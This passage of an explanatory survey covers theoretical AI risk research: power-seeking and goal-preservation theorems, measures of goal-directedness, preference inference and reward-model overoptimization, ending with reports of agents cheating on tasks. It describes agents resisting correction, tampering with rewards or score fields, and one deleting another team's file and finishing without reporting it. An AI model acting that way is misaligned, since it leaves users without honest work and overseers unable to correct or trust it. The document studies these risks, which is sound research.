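- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The first position is worth 1/9 to it and the second is worth 1/4.

Which position a random agent will probably choose depends on whether easily pleased agents are more common than demanding ones. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't tell which kind is more common, so there is no general answer to which position gives the agent more power.

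The problem matters less if an agent has a real chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney's results are therefore more useful for predicting what a machine would do if it could overpower everyone else than if it were one of many competitors, because seeking power would then be risky and could mean giving up other things it wants.

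An agent can have absolute power without taking power from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering pizza, and each is so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents that want different things and won't give way are more likely to gain power at each other's expense, but Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for future work. Sharadin (2024) is more sceptical. He examines two accounts of what it means for something to promote a goal and argues that accepting either weakens the case that AI poses an existential threat.

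The claim that power is useful is thus well supported, at least where options can be compared. Whether an agent is likely to pursue power depends on its goals, its other options and what it would have to give up. None of the theorems shows that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

### Would an agent protect its goals?

Keeping one's own goals is the best-supported item on Bostrom's list. Forum writers usually explained it with a story about Gandhi, which *Preference stability* retells. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to be murdered and knows he would murder them if he took it. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would similarly refuse to become one that doesn't care about them.

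The story allows exceptions. erratio, a LessWrong contributor, asked what would happen if only Gandhi could kill a researcher about to complete an unfriendly AI. Gandhi's present values might then give him a reason to take the pill. Omohundro likewise claimed only that almost all systems would protect their utility functions.

Gallow finds a bias toward keeping one's desires even when those desires are random. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be sure to choose the first prize. She may also care about the change itself, so there are three possible outcomes: the first prize with new desires, and either prize with her old ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two-thirds of the time.

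*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when the Gandhi argument is valid. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at each step what to do in the world and which utility function to have next. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how the change will affect its behaviour? | Result |
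|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either | It gives itself a goal that is always satisfied. |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | It is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident. |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | It makes only harmless changes. |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets up to 1 unit of utility per step. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a constant 1 per step adds up to 10, and honest play would earn an average of 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. The hedonistic agent types the command because 10 is more than 6. The realistic agent foresees that after the change it would be satisfied with any move and would play badly. If bad play would earn 0.1 per step under the original utility function,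 typing the command is worth only about 1, compared with 6 for honest play, so the realistic agent keeps playing.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every action a realistic agent takes, including any change it makes to itself, is optimal according to its original utility function. The agent can still modify itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent modified itself only when doing so was strictly better. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

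Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well by their original goals, since that is what such agents maximize. The theorem is most useful for identifying an unstated requirement of Omohundro's argument, that the agent foresee the effects of changing its goals and judge them by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which actions would modify it, and they leave how it would learn this to later work.

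A realistic agent isn't necessarily safe. It won't change its own utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it will tamper with the chess program so that the program reports a win after every move. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent that is supposed to learn what people value may modify itself to stop learning, if learning would change its current utility function.

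### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has.

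In one example from Southan, Ward and Semler, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all of the first day and doesn't press it. By the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, and she stops painting. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she is not irrational at any moment.

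A critic in the LessWrong thread *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that there is such a moment, when she decides not to press the button. At that point she still wants a blue wall, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

A commenter in the same thread asked about Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. The commenter thought she had violated her goal by abandoning it. Southan replied that Ronya never fails at a goal she holds, because she had already given this one up when she refused the cake, but added that cake wasn't the best example for the argument.

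Another commenter made the disagreement precise by distinguishing an agent that maximizes the sum of all future states' values according to its current goals from one that maximizes the sum of their values according to the goals it will have at the time. These are close to the realistic and hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues. The first agent counts the refused cake as a loss, while the second doesn't but has a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan rejected the comparison with hedonistic agents because the paper doesn't claim that AIs will change their goals, only that doing so wouldn't be instrumentally irrational.

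The critics are right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue, because that goal is about the wall, which will be unfinished whether or not she still cares. The objection is stronger against the claim that every rational agent must have goals of this kind, which neither Omohundro's argument nor the theorem establishes. Southan accepted in the thread that future AIs may well preserve their goals for other reasons, for example because people build them to be roughly like humans in this respect. That is a prediction about how developers will build AI, whereas the thesis was meant to apply to any superintelligence, however unfamiliar its design.

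## Attempts to define optimization and read goals from behaviour

The theorems about shutdown and power start from an agent with a known kind of utility function. To apply them to an actual machine, someone has to find out whether it is pursuing a goal, which one, and how effectively. Forum writers and academics have proposed formal ways to do this. We can test a definition on cases where we already have a firm opinion, such as a mouse running towards cheese or a stone lying still.

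### Counting bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finding what share of them are at least as good as the one it achieved. Optimization power is then

log₂(number of outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one).

If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent has exerted log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits of optimization. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky interpreted this number as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimizing.

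The calculation needs a list of outcomes, a baseline that gives their probabilities without the agent, and a preference ordering. Suppose a burglar leaves a safe's six-digit dial at 271828 and the safe opens. The same event can score anything from half a bit to 19.9:

| Outcomes | Baseline | What the burglar wants | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial settings | All equally likely | An open safe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
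| "Open" and "shut" | Both equally likely | An open safe | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Dial settings | First five digits already right, last one random | An open safe | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| Dial settings | All equally likely | An even number | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Dial settings | All equally likely | As high a number as possible | 728,172 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky knew that the choice of preferences needs a justification, because any sequence of thirty coin flips is a perfect success for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. He proposed attributing a goal to a system only if stating the goal, the agent's power and whatever they leave unexplained takes less space than stating the observations directly. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it wants to land heads" is no shorter than "it lands heads". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a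 system as having goals when this helps to predict it. Yudkowsky accepted that the usefulness of this stance depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human by treating them as a mechanism.

An early commenter noticed that a rare outcome isn't always evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits of optimization, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there wasn't one, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

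Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the measure reflects how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. So an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. Commenters replied that the problem itself limits how much better a solution can be. If half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1, the first bit gets an agent to 0.99 and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. They were right, but it follows that a count of bits doesn't measure how much an agent can change.

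The count is also a poor measure of skill. One commenter compared finding a number *y* for which *x* + *y* = *z*, which takes a subtraction, with finding truth values that satisfy a long logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast general method. If one candidate in a million works in each case, both solvers score 19.9 bits. Another complained that a program that tries every candidate gets the maximum score. It does so only if it has time to finish, so the score has to describe a program on particular hardware with a particular deadline. Someone else suggested testing a system against every possible goal and keeping the one with the highest score, but then realized that this would assign every system the goal of obeying the laws of physics, which every system achieves perfectly.

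### Repairs to the measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several repairs. The simplest replaces the count of outcomes with their default probabilities, which are the probabilities they would have if the agent did nothing. Two bits of optimization then means that an outcome at least this good had a default probability of one in four.

This still ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One could instead measure the share of the default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But that score depends on which outcome is worst, so adding an even worse outcome to the list can change it, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

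John Wentworth had shown that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to shortening the world's description in a suitable code, so optimization can also be measured in bits this way. But each bit is one unit of utility, so multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the agent's score by ten without changing its choices. The post found no measure that uses utilities and avoids all of these faults.

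In the comments, one reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but their scores differ enormously. A more realistic baseline would help with some cases, since a taco is more likely to turn up in Berkeley than in a desert. But the reader argued that finding that baseline is nearly the whole problem, because it requires knowing how hard each outcome is to bring about, which is what the measure was supposed to quantify.

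### Goal-directedness as predictability

The main academic successor builds on Dennett's idea. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a goal. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it:

1. Choose which decisions to explain and a utility function U that the system might be maximizing.
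2. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives predictions for agents of every degree of competence.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, and compare it with guessing at random.

For a single decision *D*, the result is

MEG = max E[log *p*(*D*) − log(1/*m*)],

where *p*(*D*) is the probability the policy gave to the decision the system made, *m* is the number of options, and the maximum is over the policies from step 2. With several decisions, one adds up the terms.

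Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is "towards the cheese, with probability 0.8", which has an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting left or right with equal probability gives ln ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

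Multiplying the utilities by ten leaves MEG unchanged, so MEG avoids the fault in Wentworth's version. It is also 0 for anything the system cannot influence. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, because the supposition predicts its behaviour equally well once the sign of the utilities is reversed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

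If the utility function is unknown, one can score the agent against every function in some class and keep the highest score. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal area, and the researchers widened that area from one square to four. The agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a bigger area is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The highest score over all utility functions stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

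The score depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If the function may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as Shah's twitching robot maximizes some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude actions and measure goals over states of the environment. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if their first moves lead to different situations.

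### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, try the definition on three unusual cases in which optimal behaviour is indistinguishable from random behaviour. In a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. A stone that wants cheese cannot move towards it. A mouse that collects black holes falls into the nearest one whichever way it steps.

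They use the empty grid to argue that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence, but they concede in a footnote that MEG is 0 there. MEG is also 0 for the stone, and for the black hole if the mouse cares only about falling in. Zero is the right answer if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. But a ravenous mouse in an empty grid also scores 0, so a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

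Their other objections are harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. Each description gives a different utility function, but in a simple grid the mouse may take the same steps under all of them. The problem gets harder with a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's decision then depends on its model of the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

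Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone chose for it. MEG scores and Yudkowsky's bits do depend on such a choice, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the candidate goals will calculate the same number. They still can't claim that a machine is goal-directed without saying towards which goals and in which situations.

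*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a policy is to result from optimizing a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to arise by chance. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart in small random environments with ten states. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put, which optimized policies did less often. They then trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations, and it could distinguish versions trained with feedback on one word fragment per text from versions trained with feedback on every fragment. This result doesn't establish whether such sparse training gives a model anything like a goal.

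Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognizable internal form. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This shows that networks with the same task need not be alike internally, but it doesn't directly refute Xu and Rivera, who used activations instead of raw weights.

### Preferences and irrationality

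MEG measures how well a given goal fits an agent's behaviour. Getting an AI to learn human values poses the opposite problem, which is to infer a person's preferences from what they do. The usual method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that people choose the best action, or choose it with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, so one has to infer their preferences and irrationality together.

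Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their skill and biases. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = *p*(*R*). For every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner produces π from *R*, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

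For example, a mouse that always runs to the cheese might want cheese and plan well, hate cheese and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy and the whole environment. An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

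The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Several absurd pairs come very close to that limit:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward function that is 0 everywhere;
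- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no complexity, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

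These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would call reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They don't prove this, but they offer arguments for it. For example, a full account of human planning would have to specify why, in one well-known experiment, people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

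People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not derived from observation, about which preferences and mistakes are likely. They hope that a few such assumptions and plenty of data will be enough to work out what someone wants. The robot in the off-switch game relied on such an assumption when it treated the human's choice as a sign of what she wanted.

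### What a capable agent reveals about its environment

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps choosing well when its environment changes must have learned how the environment works. Levine contrasts such an agent with a thermostat. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will respond to a falling temperature by cooling the room further. An agent that succeeded under every such rewiring would have to know what causes what.

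The proof extracts this knowledge from the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. In Levine's example, treatment A works only on patients with a certain gene, and treatment B works equally well on everyone. An experimenter gives the gene to a proportion α of patients and tells the agent α, but not who has the gene. An agent that wants to cure people chooses B when α is low and A when it is high. If it switches at α = ¼, the two treatments must be equally good there, so A's cure rate among carriers must be four times B's cure rate. With enough interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility.

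The reconstruction is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem covers almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the agent's decision affects its score but not the environment. It also assumes the observer knows the agent's utility function and can see its exact policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many observations the observer would need if each showed only a single action.

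Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped the restriction on what decisions can affect. Their agent receives goals with several steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action". Suppose pulling a lever releases a coin 70% of the time. The agent can meet its goal either by pressing a red button and then getting at most *k* coins from 100 pulls, or by pressing a green button and then getting more than *k*. A perfect agent presses green for every *k* up to 69 and red from 70 onwards, so the value of *k* at which it switches reveals the lever's success rate.

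In general, let P be the true probability of some transition, *n* the largest number of steps in a goal the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the lever, with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered good models from agents that failed some goals completely. The result does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next step, because its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities.

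The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Why the results are compatible

An agent's behaviour depends on its goal, its environment and how competently it pursues the goal in that environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the environment but not the goal or the competence. In the world-model theorems, the observer knows the goal, assumes high competence, and recovers the environment. The method fails without those assumptions. In the treatment example, an agent that wanted patients to stay ill and had mixed up A and B would also switch at α = ¼, in the same direction. Levine notes that nobody can recover both a goal and a world model from behaviour without further assumptions.

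The theorems are therefore of limited help to anyone worried about an AI's hidden goals. They apply to goals that the agent demonstrably achieves when asked. An observer who misjudges what the agent is trying to do will recover a false model.

Two papers from 2026 changed the conditions of the 2025 theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half. Agents therefore can't avoid learning about their environment by acting at random. The paper also proved a version that requires competence only at goals with two alternatives.

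Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that it is unrealistic to expect competence at every goal. They prove that if an agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal without randomizing, and is less than optimal, its failure rate on some sufficiently long goal will exceed any limit below 100%. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum length and whose proof uses only *n* goals. But it is a good reason to check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For a transition that passes their test, the error is at most

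1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

which lowers the bound for the lever from 0.07 to 0.03. In a maze with 625 squares, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on transitions that had passed. When they put a pen and paper on transitions that had failed, it often got stuck going round in circles.

To use the test, the examiner must already know the true probability of the transition, or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone isn't enough, because if an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as doing well. An observer who doesn't know the environment can therefore mistake incompetence for skill, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can mistake a bad planner for one with different preferences.

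## Theory and experiments on optimizing the wrong objective

Even when people know exactly what goal a machine is pursuing, it may still be the wrong one. Any objective that they write down or train into a machine will probably differ a little from what they want, and forum writers argued that even a small difference could ruin the result. Later theorems and experiments show that some errors in an objective only waste effort, while others do more damage the harder a machine optimizes.

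### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the strongest claim, that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. His main example is a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything.

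Yudkowsky argued that most expected-utility maximizers would explore as much as was efficient and then keep repeating the best option they had found. He was answering the objection that any capable mind would learn to avoid repetition, since boredom presumably evolved because it was useful. He replied that exploration is useful only up to a point, and that wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

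Yudkowsky claimed that there was more than one value whose omission would be fatal, not that this was true of every value. The post contains no model, and he said that a full defence would draw on most of what he had written for the blog. His examples depend on how values combine. Leaving out novelty destroys almost all value if other good things are worth almost nothing without it, but if values simply add up, only novelty's own contribution is lost.

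The forum reply *On the fragility of values* considers a machine that maximizes U + W, where U measures everything people value and W is an alien goal that can never contribute more than one unit. The machine will give up at most one unit of U for the sake of W, so its world will be good if losing one unit of U matters little. The reply concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out completely, and that the fragility lies in defining them.

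### Four ways a proxy fails

People usually state Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2017 Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, with examples from basketball:

- *Regressional*: Height helps in basketball, but so do other things. A team that picks the tallest candidate will usually miss the best player.
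- *Extremal*: A relationship that holds in the normal range can break down outside it. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: Good players tend to be tall, but practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller.
- *Adversarial*: If candidates know that a team selects for height, they may lie about theirs.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that regressional error may not be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection matters for AI because regressional error alone makes a good choice look better than it is, but doesn't make it bad. The fragility argument works only if the proxy stops helping or starts to do harm.

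### Omitted attributes and shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a version of Yudkowsky's claim. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of *L* attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state *s* is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. A robot maximizes an objective that includes fewer than *L* of the attributes.

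The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

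Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources for something in its objective.

The damage depends on how bad the minimum is. The designer in the example loses about 2 of her original 16 points of utility. If her utility were the product of the four attributes, it would rise from 49 to 625 and then fall to 0, which is much closer to the outcome Yudkowsky had in mind.

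A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited damage. Name any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually push the person below it, whichever attributes its objective includes, if two things are true:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. More precisely, the possible states that reach any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set.
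- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for instance, if utility and resource costs both add up across attributes, costs never become negligible, and each attribute's benefit relative to its cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases. Without it, the guarantee fails, because for some objectives the robot could do as well as possible while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

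The theorem holds however the robot optimizes, but it assumes that the attributes compete. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* pointed out that things can be plentiful without anyone maximizing them. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, although nobody is trying to. If something people value is a by-product of what the machine pursues, leaving it out of the objective may do no harm. The model excludes such cases because increasing any attribute always uses up resources that the others need.

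### Selecting on a noisy score

An objective can also include everything that matters but measure it with random error. Let V be an option's true value, X the error, and U = V + X the proxy score. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value of an option with score *u* is

E[V | U = *u*] = *u* × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to model regressional error. When V and X have equal variance, the expected true value is half the score, because V and X contribute equally to it on average.

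Suppose an option's score is its true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from the 1,000 by true value would give an average true value of 3.2, but choosing from more options by the noisy score still improves the result.

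This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers accepting only options that score above a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to that of all options as the threshold keeps rising.

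For example, suppose the true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² for every *t* above 1. An error above 100 occurs once in 10,000 options, but a true value above 10 occurs only about once in 10²³. An option that scores above 100 therefore almost certainly does so because of error. The average true value is about 0.2 among options that score above 10, and about 0.02 among those that score above 100.

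Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but it only means that optimization is useless. Selecting this way does no worse than choosing at random, whereas the content system ended up below its starting point. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error's tail shrinks fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

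### Over-optimized reward models

Training language models gave researchers a way to measure these effects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, so optimizing for its scores should eventually make the answers worse.

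Checking this with real people would have required a huge number of comparisons, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

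They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities of the possible answers haven't changed. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

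- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level at *d* = 5, which would require about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 answers and tested it with up to 60,000.

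Simple regressional error does not fully explain the fall, because under the normal model above, the gold score should keep rising with the proxy score. Either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The more capable model did not exploit the proxy's errors more, which is some evidence against a simple link between capability and proxy failure, though the comparison covers only two model sizes.

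Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Kwa and colleagues proved that it may give no protection when rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose that the original model's answers earn a reward above one million with probability 10⁻¹², and that training raises this probability to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by about a thousand or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 and the answers are hardly any better, because 99.9% of them are as before.

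Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best example 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to make this kind of exploit worthwhile. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed. But the reassuring theorems also require errors to be independent of true quality, and they think that errors in real reward models are not.

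Later experiments confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* curve, fits about as well, so the data don't clearly favour either formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new law that includes the amount of preference data and accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

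All these studies use another model in place of human judgement, and the worst outcome is a bad answer. They show that over-optimization happens and is fairly predictable, but not that it leads to catastrophe.

### How often current agents cheat

Today's AI agents can pass the check on a task without doing what the user wanted. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four deliberately flawed training environments. Models learned to exploit the flaw in every one, without any instruction to cheat. In one, they edited the field that held their score instead of solving the programming task.

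Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the wider range of results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
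|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

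One of the cheats resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The request mentioned free space but not the other team's work, and the two competed for the same disk.

The table shows that the gap between the stated task and the intended one still matters in practice. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with capability. Developers' training choices evidently make a large difference.

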